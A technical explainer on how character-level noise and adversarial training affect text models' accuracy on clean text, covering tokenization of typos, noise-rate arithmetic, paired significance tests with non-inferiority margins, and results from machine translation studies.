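# The clean-accuracy cost of character-noise and adversarial training in text models

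## Character noise, adversarial training and clean accuracy

Developers mostly train text models, such as sentiment classifiers and translation systems, on carefully edited prose, but people often use them while typing on phones. Misspellings can make these models much less accurate, and one simple remedy is to add misspellings to the training data. Researchers either choose the misspellings at random or search for the ones that most mislead the model at that point in training, which is called adversarial training. Either method usually makes a model better at handling typos, but the effect on its accuracy on correctly spelled text is less settled.

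### What a typo does to the input

In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) took a line from a film review and replaced about 5% of its characters with neighbours on the keyboard. This changed "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature" to "that loves 8ts characters abd communicates something rathee beautiful about human natuee".

A person can read this with a slight stumble. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, receives the text as pieces rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into words and word fragments (subwords) from a fixed vocabulary, always taking the longest piece that matches and then continuing with the rest of the word. The vocabulary contains "nature", so the correct spelling stays whole, but it does not contain "natuee", which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". Similarly, "rathee" becomes "rat" and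 "hee", and "8ts" becomes "8" and "ts". The vocabulary happens to contain "abd", so that typo stays in one piece, but the piece is unrelated to "and". In total, the four wrong letters replace four familiar pieces with eight others.

This matters because the model represents each piece as a learned vector, or list of numbers. Kumar and colleagues argue that the vectors for "nat", "ue" and "e" do not combine into anything close to the vector for "nature". Splitting alone does no harm. BERT also splits the correctly spelled "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", which together convey the meaning well enough. But a typo tends to produce unrelated pieces, and sometimes pieces that rarely occurred in training. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can split into "ass" and the rare fragment "sembly".

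A character model receives the same review line as a string of letters, and 73 of its 77 letters are unchanged and in their old places. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, and list what several of those tokenizers do when someone types "doctro" for "doctor":

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
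| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT (multilingual BERT) | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (single bytes, which in English are letters) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens (the pieces a tokenizer produces) change when text is edited, using five tokenizers. Editing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, whereas deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained one character model and three subword models identically on sentence similarity. With 10% of the characters replaced, the character model kept 70% of its score on clean text, and the subword models kept 49 to 55% of theirs.

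Fragmentation probably explains most of the harm typos do, but not all of it. On the English typo questions in *TokSuite*, the model with byte input lost 17% of its accuracy, while the one with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer lost only 8%. Those questions derive from forty originals, so the gap may be due to chance. Still, taking letters as input does not make a model immune to typos. Character models typically learn filters for particular sequences of letters, which a typo breaks, as Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*.

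### The four edits

Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate the four basic edits on the word "whale":

- Deletion removes a character: "whle".
- Insertion adds one: "wxhale".
- Substitution replaces one with another: "whalz".
- A swap exchanges two neighbours: "wahle".

Papers differ in how they name and count character edits. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017) calls a substitution a "flip". It also uses a much harsher edit, the scramble, which shuffles the letters between a word's first and last ("repciet" for "receipt"). Work on attacks usually measures the difference between two texts by Levenshtein distance, which *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) defines as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. A swap is not one of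 these operations, so turning "whale" into "wahle" takes two edits, and an attacker limited to one edit cannot do it.

Training on edited text assumes that the edit doesn't change the right answer. In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) assume this holds up to a character error rate of roughly 20%, beyond which a human reader might no longer recover the intended word. A single edit can also break the assumption. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, a swap turns the price 10.74 into 1.074, and no reader could recover the original. Collisions, edits that turn one real word into another, are a milder case. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of their fourteen models answered incorrectly, although both words have their own tokens.

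Random edits also only approximate the errors people make when they type. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish natural misspellings, which are found in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. They add a hybrid class, in which a program inserts errors from a list of real ones. Most training uses synthetic noise because it is easy to produce and control.

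### How much noise is "10% noise"?

A noise rate means little unless readers know whether it is a share of characters, words or training examples, because the three can differ by a factor of ten.

The share of training words that are edited equals the share of examples that are noised times the share of words edited in each. If a developer adds noise to 40% of the training examples and edits 10% of the words in each, then 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of all training words are edited, assuming the noised examples are about as long as the rest. Karpukhin and colleagues also use 40%, but they apply it to words. Each word has a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of the four edits, so the share of edited words is ten times that in the first example.

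From characters to words, the length of the word comes in. If each character has probability *p* of an edit, a word of *n* letters receives *np* edits on average, and the chance that it receives at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For six-letter words:

| Characters edited | Average edits per word | Words with at least one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 47% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 74% |
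| 30% | 1.8 | 88% |

A 10% character noise rate puts a typo in about every second word, a rule of thumb that Heigold and colleagues also give. Longer words are more likely to be misspelled, and at this rate a twelve-letter word has a 72% chance. If 40% of six-letter words each contain one edit, the character rate is about 6.7%.

The clean share, the part of the training data left unedited, needs the same care. For translation, Heigold and colleagues left 50% of sentences entirely clean. If 60% of words are left clean instead, a twenty-word sentence stays entirely clean with probability 0.6²⁰, or about once in 27,000 draws, so the model sees almost no clean sentences.

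### Three training objectives

Write *x* for an input text, *y* for its correct answer and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*; θ) is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the training data *D* as small as possible (𝔼 stands for an average):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(x,y;\theta)\,\big]$$

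Random-noise training adds a term for edited text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,L(x,y;\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim N(x)}\big[L(\tilde{x},y;\theta)\big]\Big]$$

Here *N*(*x*) is the random process that edits *x*, x̃ is one edited copy, and α sets how much the edited copies count. The answer *y* is the same in both terms. Namysl and colleagues trained systems that find names in text with this form of objective and equal weight on both terms (α = 1). The program approximates the inner average by drawing an edited copy at each training step, and the draws average out over many steps.

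Many recipes skip the sum and replace a share *q* of the examples with edited versions. This is equivalent to using the sum with α = *q*/(1 − *q*), so noising 40% of examples corresponds to an α of about 0.67. The word-by-word recipe of Karpukhin and colleagues fits this form less well because it has almost no clean-sentence term, so their model learns about clean text mostly from the untouched words inside noisy sentences.

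Adversarial training replaces the average over edits with the worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,L(x,y;\theta) + \alpha\max_{x':\;d(x,x')\le k} L(x',y;\theta)\Big]$$

The distance *d* is usually Levenshtein distance and *k* is the edit budget, so the maximum is over every text within *k* edits of the original. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes a similar objective in which the attacker shifts the word vectors instead of the letters, and the shifted vectors need not match any text a person could type. *HotFlip* (2017) edits the text itself. It picks damaging edits using the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The edited texts can then go into each training batch.

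Finding the exact maximum takes a lot of computation because a text of *n* characters over an alphabet of *C* symbols has roughly 2*nC* neighbours at distance one. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) count up to 33,742 for a sentence in SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, and up to 85,686 for an item in the news collection AG-News. At two edits, they could no longer check them all. In practice, adversarial training therefore uses the worst edit that a search finds, which may not be the true maximum.

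A model's average loss over character edits can be very different from its maximum loss. Suppose a classifier gets a review right in all but three of its 30,000 one-edit variants. A random edit produces one of those three once in ten thousand tries, so they barely affect the average loss, but an attacker needs only one of them to cause an error.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the cost

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unmodified test text. Robust accuracy at budget *k* is the share of test texts for which the model is right on every version within *k* edits, including the original. One of the AG-News classifiers that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained has a clean accuracy of 74.8%. Testing every version within one edit gives a robust accuracy of 62.1% at *k* = 1. At *k* = 2, a search-based attack lowers the figure to 46.5%, and the true robust accuracy could be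 lower because the search can miss edits that cause errors.

The fall from 74.8% to 62.1% happens within one model, and it is not the clean-accuracy cost. The cost compares two models on the same clean test text:

$$\text{cost} = \text{clean accuracy (normal training)} - \text{clean accuracy (noise or adversarial training)}$$

Tao and colleagues give four examples, from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on two tasks. Adding noise to the training data raised the smaller model's clean accuracy from 67% to 68% on news topics but lowered it from 90% to 87% on film reviews. The larger model's clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72% on news topics and stayed at 91% on reviews. They describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged, within a point of the baseline, but this is true in only two of the four cases.

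Kumar and colleagues report that BERT's score on film reviews falls from 0.93 to 0.79 when they add 5% character noise to both the training and test text. This drop is not evidence that training on noise causes a loss of clean accuracy, because they don't show how the noise-trained model would do on clean reviews.

Some tasks are scored with measures other than accuracy. Name-finding systems get an F1 score, which combines the share of real names found with the share of reported names that are correct. Translation is usually scored with BLEU, which rates output from 0 to 100 by how many of its one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Higher is better, but scores are comparable only on the same test set. The clean-accuracy cost in F1 or BLEU is again the score with normal training minus the score with noise training.

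### Does protection have to be paid for on clean text?

There was reason to expect that training on character noise or adversarial examples would lower a text model's accuracy on clean text. Adversarial training on images had lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. In early translation experiments by Belinkov and Bisk, training on real misspellings significantly hurt the translation of clean text, according to Karpukhin and colleagues.

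Their own results look much milder. Training on the four random edits lowered BLEU by 0.67 on clean German and 0.39 on clean Czech, and raised it by 0.33 on French. Namysl and colleagues also found little loss of clean accuracy across eight pairings of model and dataset in English and German. Clean F1 rose in five pairings and fell by at most 0.31 points in the other three, while F1 on text with simulated scanning errors rose by 8 to 13 points.

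Other kinds of protection can reduce clean accuracy substantially. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also built classifiers with mathematically provable resistance to edits, by limiting how much any single edit can change the output. On SST-2, that constraint lowered clean accuracy from between 86 and 89% to between 63 and 67%, a drop of 20 points or more. These were small one-layer networks, and a provable guarantee is a much stricter requirement than ordinary noise training, so the drop is a poor guide to what a typical developer would see. Still, the effect of robustness methods on clean accuracy can range from a small gain to a severe loss, and someone training a model needs to know which choices affect it.

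## Measuring what noise training costs on clean text

Most of the clean-text changes described so far are smaller than one point, and differences of that size also arise by chance. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) fine-tuned the same classifier on 8,000 examples with three random seeds, and its accuracy on clean Portuguese text was 95.9%, 96.3% and 95.8%. To detect a half-point drop in accuracy, a developer has to control for this variation between seeds and several other influences.

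### Two models that differ only in the noise

The baseline should have the same starting model, examples, number of training steps and tuning effort as the noise-trained model, and differ only in the noise. Tuning effort is easy to overlook. A developer who tries ten learning rates for the noise-trained model but uses the default for the baseline will measure the benefit of the search together with the effect of the noise.

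Training each model several times with different seeds and averaging the results reduces the random variation. The three runs above have a standard deviation of roughly 0.26 points, so two single runs of the same recipe typically differ by about 0.4 points, and two three-run averages by about 0.2.

Both models then answer the same clean test items and a noisy copy of them, so that any loss of accuracy on clean text can be weighed against any gain on noisy text. Before looking at any test results, the developer writes down the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy, called the non-inferiority margin. The idea comes from drug trials, where a new treatment can be acceptable even if it is slightly less effective than the old one, provided it has other advantages.

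### The paired calculation

On most test items the two models are both right or both wrong, and those items don't affect the difference between them. Of *n* items, let *b* be the number that only the normally trained model gets right (lost through noise training) and *c* the number that only the noise-trained model gets right (gained). Then:

$$\text{change} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

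The change is the clean-accuracy cost with its sign reversed. Its standard error is derived by scoring each item +1 if it was gained, −1 if it was lost and 0 otherwise. The average score is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and the average squared score is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Subtracting the square of the average score from the average squared score gives the variance of a single item's score. Dividing this variance by *n* and taking the square root gives the formula.

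Suppose that, on a test set of 2,000 items, the noise-trained model gets 60 items wrong that the baseline got right, and 45 right that the baseline got wrong. Accuracy changes by −15/2,000, or −0.75 points. The standard error is √(105 − 0.11)/2,000, or about 0.51 points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −1.75 to +0.25 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing results whenever two models answer the same questions, because it adds precision without requiring more data. In the example, if the baseline was right on 90% of the items, treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the interval to between −2.6 and +1.1.

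With several seeds, the item scores become fractions. If two of three baseline runs and all three noise-trained runs get an item right, its score *d* is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The change is still the average score, and the standard error takes its general form:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Some papers use the spread over seeds as their only error bar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this ignores the variation due to which questions happened to be in the test. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both always give the same answers, repeated runs would show no spread, yet a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

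An error bar calculated only from the test items can also mislead, because a bad training run can make many answers wrong at once. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences between pairs than chance would predict on one benchmark, and fewer on another. So it is worth reporting the change for each seed as well as the average. If the three changes are −2, +0.5 and +1.5, their average of zero is weak evidence that noise training leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

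The formulas also assume that the items are independent. Ten noisy versions of one sentence are not, and the simplest remedy is to average their scores and count the sentence once. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

BLEU and F1 are not averages over items, so they need a different method, usually the paired bootstrap. A program draws *n* test sentences at random with replacement, computes both models' scores on that sample, records the difference, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

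### Passing a margin

The worked example passes a 2-point margin because the largest loss in the interval is 1.75 points. It fails a 1-point margin, so the test can't rule out a true loss of more than 1 point, but failing doesn't show that the loss is that large.

Brom and Weigang distinguish three claims, which for a change in accuracy look like this:

| Claim about the noise-trained model | What the interval must show |
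|---|---|
| Superior | 95% interval entirely above zero |
| Non-inferior | 95% interval entirely above minus the margin |
| Equivalent | 90% interval entirely between minus and plus the margin |

If the interval contains zero and none of the three conditions holds, they report "no difference detected" and do not treat the models as equal, because small tests rarely detect a difference. With 200 test items, of which 6 are lost and 4 gained, the interval runs from −4.1 to +2.1 points. A paper could truthfully report no significant difference from these data, although they are compatible with a 4-point drop in accuracy. An interval from −0.9 to −0.2 shows a real drop, but one that is acceptable under a 1-point margin.

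The margin should come from the use of the model. For a service that sorts a million messages a day, one point means 10,000 more mistakes daily, which may or may not matter. The margin then determines how large the test set must be. In the worked example the models disagree about 5.25% of the items. If they disagree that often and the true cost is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly these numbers:

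| Margin | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 4,100 |
| 0.5 points | 16,500 |

Many standard test sets are too small for a strict margin. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (Piedboeuf and Langlais, 2024) uses a version of SST-2 with 1,821 test reviews. At the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend 1.05 points either way, so even two models with identical scores would fail a 1-point margin. Small gains in accuracy, such as the one HotFlip reports from adversarial training, need the same scrutiny as small losses.

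### An example of the design

The noise experiment by Brom and Weigang follows this procedure closely. It is part of an audit of typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. The experiment tested Laya, an open-weight model with 322 million parameters, on MASSIVE, a collection of short requests to voice assistants. The model had to choose among five possible intentions, such as asking about the weather or playing music.

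The researchers fine-tuned Laya on Portuguese requests, after removing 240 that appeared word for word in the test data. For the noise-trained version, a program applied a randomly chosen edit to half of the training requests: keyboard typos, swapped words, missing punctuation, missing accents, or a mixture of all of these. The baseline used the same recipe without the noise, and both versions had three seeds. The researchers set a 2-point margin and chose in advance to count the noisy test that used the mixture, with typos in 10% of the words.

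| Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +0.3 (−0.1 to +0.8) | +1.6 (+0.7 to +2.4) |
| English | +0.3 (−0.2 to +0.8) | +0.8 (+0.1 to +1.5) |

On clean text, the noise-trained model is non-inferior in both languages. Brom and Weigang chose a 2-point margin because they thought a paired comparison on their data could not establish non-inferiority with a smaller one. But these intervals extend only 0.1 and 0.2 points below zero, so the model would also have met a half-point margin set in advance. On noisy Portuguese text, the baseline's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.0%, and noise training recovered about half of that loss.

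Whether noise training helps overall depends on how much of the real input is noisy. If a share *s* of it is, the overall change is (1 − *s*) times the clean change plus *s* times the noisy change. At the pessimistic ends of both Portuguese intervals, a loss of 0.1 points on clean text and a gain of 0.7 on noisy text, noise training helps overall once more than one request in eight is noisy. The same calculation for English gives two in three, because the gain on noisy text might be as small as 0.1 points. At the central estimates, noise training helps on both clean and noisy text, so it helps overall whatever the share of noisy input.

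The experiment tests a fairly mild form of noise training. It applied a noise operation to half of the requests, and the operation that removes capitals and punctuation had little to change because MASSIVE is already in lower case. The English figures come from a model fine-tuned only in Portuguese, so they show whether the effect carries over to another language. The test noise came from the same operations as the training noise, and the gain might be smaller on real users' typos. Brom and Weigang class the result as exploratory, although they specified the analysis before the runs.

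Accuracy on a random-noise test set also isn't a substitute for robust accuracy. With random typos in 10% of the words, the accuracy of a version of Laya fine-tuned without noise fell from 97.3% to 94.4% in Portuguese. When a search chose the most damaging typo, that single typo changed the model's decision on 27.5% of 200 requests.

### What else can move the numbers

An apparent gain on clean text may come from extra training. If a developer adds noisy copies to the data and keeps the number of passes the same, the noise-trained model takes more steps than the baseline. Piedboeuf and Langlais tested this explanation for other kinds of data augmentation, such as replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on very small training sets and added ten altered versions of each example. As a control, they repeated the original examples ten times. With 20 original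 examples, the average score over five datasets was 56.6 without additions, 57.8 with word edits and 57.6 with plain copies, so repetition alone produced 1.0 of the 1.2 points gained with word edits.

Weak baselines also made augmentation look more effective than it was in earlier work. On a question-classification task, careful fine-tuning alone raised BERT from a published 79.4 to 91.6. These effects are probably smaller with thousands of examples, but the plain-copy control is easy to run and also works for typos. If the clean-text gain disappears when the baseline is trained on clean copies, the noise did not cause it.

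When noisy sentences replace clean ones, the comparison can instead overstate the cost of noise, because the model sees less clean text than the baseline. A third model, trained only on the sentences left clean, helps to interpret a drop in clean accuracy. If it does worse on clean text than the noise-trained model, the noisy sentences helped, but less than the clean ones they replaced would have.

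Papers don't always specify whether the program adds noise once, before training, or afresh in each epoch (one pass through the data). Over ten epochs, a fixed noisy copy of 10,000 sentences gives the model the same 10,000 misspelled versions ten times, whereas fresh noise gives it up to 100,000 different ones. A model can memorise the fixed copy, in which case its loss keeps falling on the noisy training text but not on newly misspelled validation text. Repeating the experiment with a second fixed copy shows how much the result depended on the particular typos.

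The measured loss in clean accuracy also depends on which checkpoint, or saved state of the model, is tested. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), which compares BERT and other text models with models that read text as images, fine-tuned every model on 24,000 clean examples, selected checkpoints by their clean validation scores, and then tested them on typos. For noise training, that rule favours checkpoints that lose little clean accuracy and may miss those that handle typos best. Selecting on noisy validation text does the reverse. Plotting both scores during training shows how much the measured loss depends on the rule, and the same rule should be used for the noise-trained model and the clean-trained model it is compared with.

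Trying several noise rates creates a similar problem if the developer uses the test set to pick the best one. Suppose none of five rates affects clean accuracy, and each measurement has an independent error of about half a point. The highest-scoring rate will appear to raise accuracy by about 0.6 points on average. That gain should shrink on test items that weren't used to choose the rate.

Relative measures of robustness can hide the clean-accuracy cost of noise training. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* measures the harm from typos as the percentage of a model's own clean accuracy that it loses, but also gives absolute accuracies. For example, a baseline that falls from 90% on clean text to 81% on noisy text loses 10% of its clean accuracy. A noise-trained model that falls from 85% to 81% loses less than 5%, so it looks twice as robust, although it is no better on noisy text and five points worse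 on clean text.

"Clean" test sets often contain typos, since "clean" here only means that no edits were added. Noise training may help on the items with typos and hide a loss on the others. If a tenth of the items contain typos and accuracy rises by 5 points on those but falls by 0.6 points on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 points. Using a spelling checker to split the test set and computing the change for each group would reveal the loss.

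When a model writes out its answers instead of choosing a label, grading can change its score even if its ability stays the same. Suppose a program grades coding answers by running only the last block of code in each. A model that starts to write one block instead of several may then score higher without programming any better. A second grading method would expose the problem, as would reading the items on which the two models differ. The worked example has only 105 such items, few enough to read in an afternoon, and reading them is also a good way to start looking for the cause of a real drop.

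An average can hide a serious loss on a small group of inputs, most likely those with names or rare words. If 5% of the items depend on a rare name and accuracy on them falls by 10 points, the average falls by only half a point and could pass a 1-point margin. Large differences between groups do occur. Brom and Weigang measured the gap between Laya's stated confidence and its actual accuracy before they fine-tuned it, and in Portuguese the gap was 4.5 points overall but 31 points on requests about dates and times.

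Splitting an ordinary test set by group often leaves too few items to detect such a loss. With 100 items about rare names and disagreement on 15 of them, the interval extends more than 7 points either way. A developer who cares about rare names needs a separate test set with many more of them, and a margin for that set.

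## Choosing the noise type, the noise rate and the clean share

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups trained translation systems on misspelled text and measured how well they translated clean text. One group's systems lost up to 14 BLEU, another's lost at most about 1, and the third's changed by less than 1 in either direction. Much of the difference seems to come from three choices that anyone training on noise has to make: which edits to use, how many words to edit, and how much text to leave unedited.

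### A model that learned the wrong spellings

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) translated TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English. Their charCNN model builds one vector for each word from its letters, using 1,000 filters that slide along the word and respond to particular letter sequences. They trained it from scratch on 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs per language.

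For each kind of noise, they replaced the whole training set with a single noisy copy and used that same copy throughout training. The most realistic copy used real misspellings, collected from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' essays. Whenever a word in the talks had a known misspelling, a program put one in. The German list covered only 1,344 words, but these were evidently common, because the program replaced 37% of the words in the German training text. It replaced 40% in French and 46% in Czech.

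The other copies used artificial noise, and one mixed three kinds by giving each sentence fully shuffled words, keyboard typos or real misspellings at random. The models then had these BLEU scores on clean text:

| Training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 34.79 | 25.99 |
| Letters between first and last shuffled | 42.46 | 34.32 | 23.81 |
| Two inner letters swapped in each word | 39.01 | 32.66 | 24.22 |
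| All letters shuffled | 39.53 | 33.65 | 23.44 |
| One keyboard typo in each word | 38.49 | 32.87 | 23.15 |
| Three noises mixed | 36.97 | 31.29 | 21.30 |
| Real misspellings | 28.77 | 25.79 | 18.04 |

Real misspellings altered fewer than half of the words but did by far the most damage, probably because the program replaced every word that had a listed misspelling. For example, the German list gives "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"), so the correct spelling disappeared from the training text. The same happened to about 40% of the words in that text, and their correct spellings first appeared in the clean test.

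Its scores on misspelled text fit this explanation. The German model reached 34.59 on text with real misspellings, almost exactly what the normally trained model achieved on clean text, but only 25.79 on clean text. It had learned a different way of spelling German and had not become tolerant of errors. (The misspellings in the test came from the same lists, so 34.59 says little about how it would handle others.)

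Swapping two inner letters had a similar but milder effect. A four-letter word has only one pair of inner letters, so an English "with" would always become "wtih". The French model trained on swaps scored 42.56 on swapped text and 39.01 on clean text. If the program allows the original order, shuffling the inner letters leaves a four-letter word unchanged half the time and a five-letter word unchanged one time in six. This may be why training on shuffled letters lowered clean scores so little in French and German, although in Czech it lowered them slightly more than training on swaps did.

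The absence of correct spellings can't be the whole explanation, because the copy with keyboard typos misspelled every word and training on it lowered BLEU by only 1.9 to 4.1 points. Those typos were more varied, however. "Trotzdem" could appear in dozens of forms, each with seven of its eight letters right, and the correct spelling resembles all of them. The lists of real misspellings had fewer than three forms per word on average. Many of the French misspellings were also correct spellings of other words or verb forms, such as homophones and wrong verb endings. If "ces" ("these") regularly becomes "ses" ("his" or "her"), the model learns a wrong meaning for a correctly spelled word.

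One of the mixtures supports this. When half of the training sentences had keyboard typos and half had real misspellings, the French model lost 4.1 BLEU on clean text, compared with 13.8 for real misspellings alone, although the mixture left even fewer words correctly spelled. The German loss fell from 9.0 to 4.4, but the Czech loss fell only from 8.0 to 6.4.

### Two recipes that cost little

Heigold and colleagues had already tried a milder form of noise training on German-to-English news translation. They took a model fully trained on clean text and trained it further on a mixture in which 50% of the sentences were clean, 20% had letter swaps, 20% had letter substitutions and 10% had scrambled words. The swaps and substitutions were each applied at a rate of 5% of characters. Noise at that rate alters about a quarter of six-letter words, so the mixture altered somewhere between 10 and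 20% of all words.

Clean BLEU fell from 31.6 to 30.4 with subword input and from 30.7 to 30.6 with character input. On text with the same mixture of noise, the subword model gained 3.7 BLEU and the character model gained 7.4. Starting from a model trained on clean text may have helped as much as the clean half of the mixture, and there was no control model that continued training on clean sentences only.

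They also trained models to label each German word with its part of speech and grammatical features, replacing 10, 20 or 30% of the characters in the training text. Accuracy on noisy text depended little on which of the three rates they used, and they report almost no loss on clean text. At 30%, only 12% of six-letter words stay intact, which sounds like far too few. But random edits spread the misspellings thinly. If each letter changes with probability *p* to any of the other *C* − 1 letters of the alphabet, the correct spelling is

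$$\frac{(1-p)(C-1)}{p}$$

times as common as any particular misspelling with one wrong letter. With 30 letters and *p* = 0.3, that is about 68 times. Even in very noisy text, the correct spelling is still the form of the word that the model meets most often.

Karpukhin and colleagues used the TED talks again in 2019 with a transformer, a newer kind of network, which also built its word vectors from letters. They left 60% of words clean and made new edits in every epoch, and clean BLEU changed only slightly (−0.67 in German, +0.33 in French, −0.39 in Czech). They trained only on random edits but tested on real misspellings, so the model could not have memorised the test errors. On German text, training on noise raised BLEU by 0.2 when 2.4% of the words were misspelled, by 3.4 at 9.7%, and by 10.85 at 39%. The largest gains in French and Czech were 8.0 and 2.3.

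Interpolating between the test sets suggests that noise training starts to help once about 1.8% of the words are misspelled in German and 2.3% in Czech. In French, it helped even on clean text. The German and Czech estimates rest on small BLEU differences, so they support only a rough threshold of around 2% of words.

### Which words stay clean

The table orders the main results by the share of words left clean. The shares for mixtures are estimates from the recipes.

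| Training | Clean share | Noise rate | Cost in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, keyboard typos | Almost none | One letter in nearly every word | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, three noises mixed | About 20% of words | About 80% of words | 3.5 to 5.6 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, real misspellings | 54 to 63% of words, always the same ones | 37 to 46% of words | 8.0 to 13.8 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues, four random edits | 60% of words, redrawn each epoch | 40% of words | −0.3 to 0.7 |
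| Heigold and colleagues, subword input | 50% of sentences, 80 to 90% of words | 10 to 20% of words | 1.2 |
| Heigold and colleagues, character input | 50% of sentences, 80 to 90% of words | 10 to 20% of words | 0.1 |

Training on real misspellings lowered BLEU on clean text by at least 8 points, while training on random edits lowered it by less than 1, even though both altered roughly 40% of the words in the same TED talks. So the overall noise rate can't explain the difference. Random edits left every word longer than one letter correctly spelled about 60% of the time, whereas real misspellings left some words always right and others always wrong. This suggests measuring the clean share separately for each word, for example as the percentage of times "trotzdem" is spelled correctly in the training data.

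That is still an inference, because the studies differ in several ways. Karpukhin and colleagues used a different network, artificial errors and fresh noise, any of which could account for part of the gap. Heigold and colleagues used different data from the other two studies and started from a trained model. None of the three studies varied only the clean share.

*Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers* (2018) compared systems trained only on sentences with grammatical errors to systems trained on those sentences plus the clean originals. Adding the originals consistently gave better systems, and the paper concluded that "one cannot just train on noisy data". It also gave those systems more text to train on, which may explain some of the difference. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) has a better control, comparing translation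 models fine-tuned on sentences with one error each to models fine-tuned on matching clean sentences. Fine-tuning on the errors didn't lower translation quality on clean text, which is perhaps unsurprising when nearly every word stays intact.

### Which edits to use

Training on one kind of noise often gives no protection against another. Belinkov and Bisk's normally trained French model scored 8.26 on text with keyboard typos, while the model trained on swapped letters scored only 4.85. Training on keyboard typos left the score on text with swapped letters unchanged at about 10.5. Training on fully shuffled words was a partial exception, because the resulting model also worked on words with swapped letters or shuffled middles. Its filters nearly averaged each word's letters, which a simpler model called meanChar does by design. The model trained on shuffled words still scored only 3.11 on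 keyboard typos.

Heigold and colleagues likewise found that a mismatch in error type between training and test can do more harm than a mismatch in noise rate. A developer with limited time should therefore focus more on covering the kinds of errors expected in use than on tuning the rate.

For each of the four basic edits, Karpukhin and colleagues trained models with only that edit and models with only the other three. On German text with the maximum number of real misspellings, the model trained without noise scored 12.49 and the one trained with all four edits scored 23.34.

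| Edit | BLEU with only this edit | BLEU with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion matters most on both measures, and swaps add almost nothing once the other three edit types are present. Substitution doesn't help on its own, but it adds 3.1 BLEU as part of the mixture. Some of the mixture's advantage may come from its higher noise rate, since it had noise in 40% of the words, compared with only 10% for the models trained on a single edit type.

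The value of deletion probably also reflects the test text. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German misspellings by hand and found that 32% were missing letters, as in "Babysiter". Another 34% were phonetic, and many of these also drop a letter, as in "Trozdem". The ranking could be different for a language or keyboard where people make other mistakes.

These scores are all on noisy text, so they show which edits protect the model but not which ones lower clean accuracy. Karpukhin and colleagues don't give clean scores for the separate edits. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on swaps and training on keyboard substitutions lowered clean scores by similar amounts, but they didn't test deletion or insertion. So there is no good evidence that dropping any one of the four edits would improve clean accuracy.

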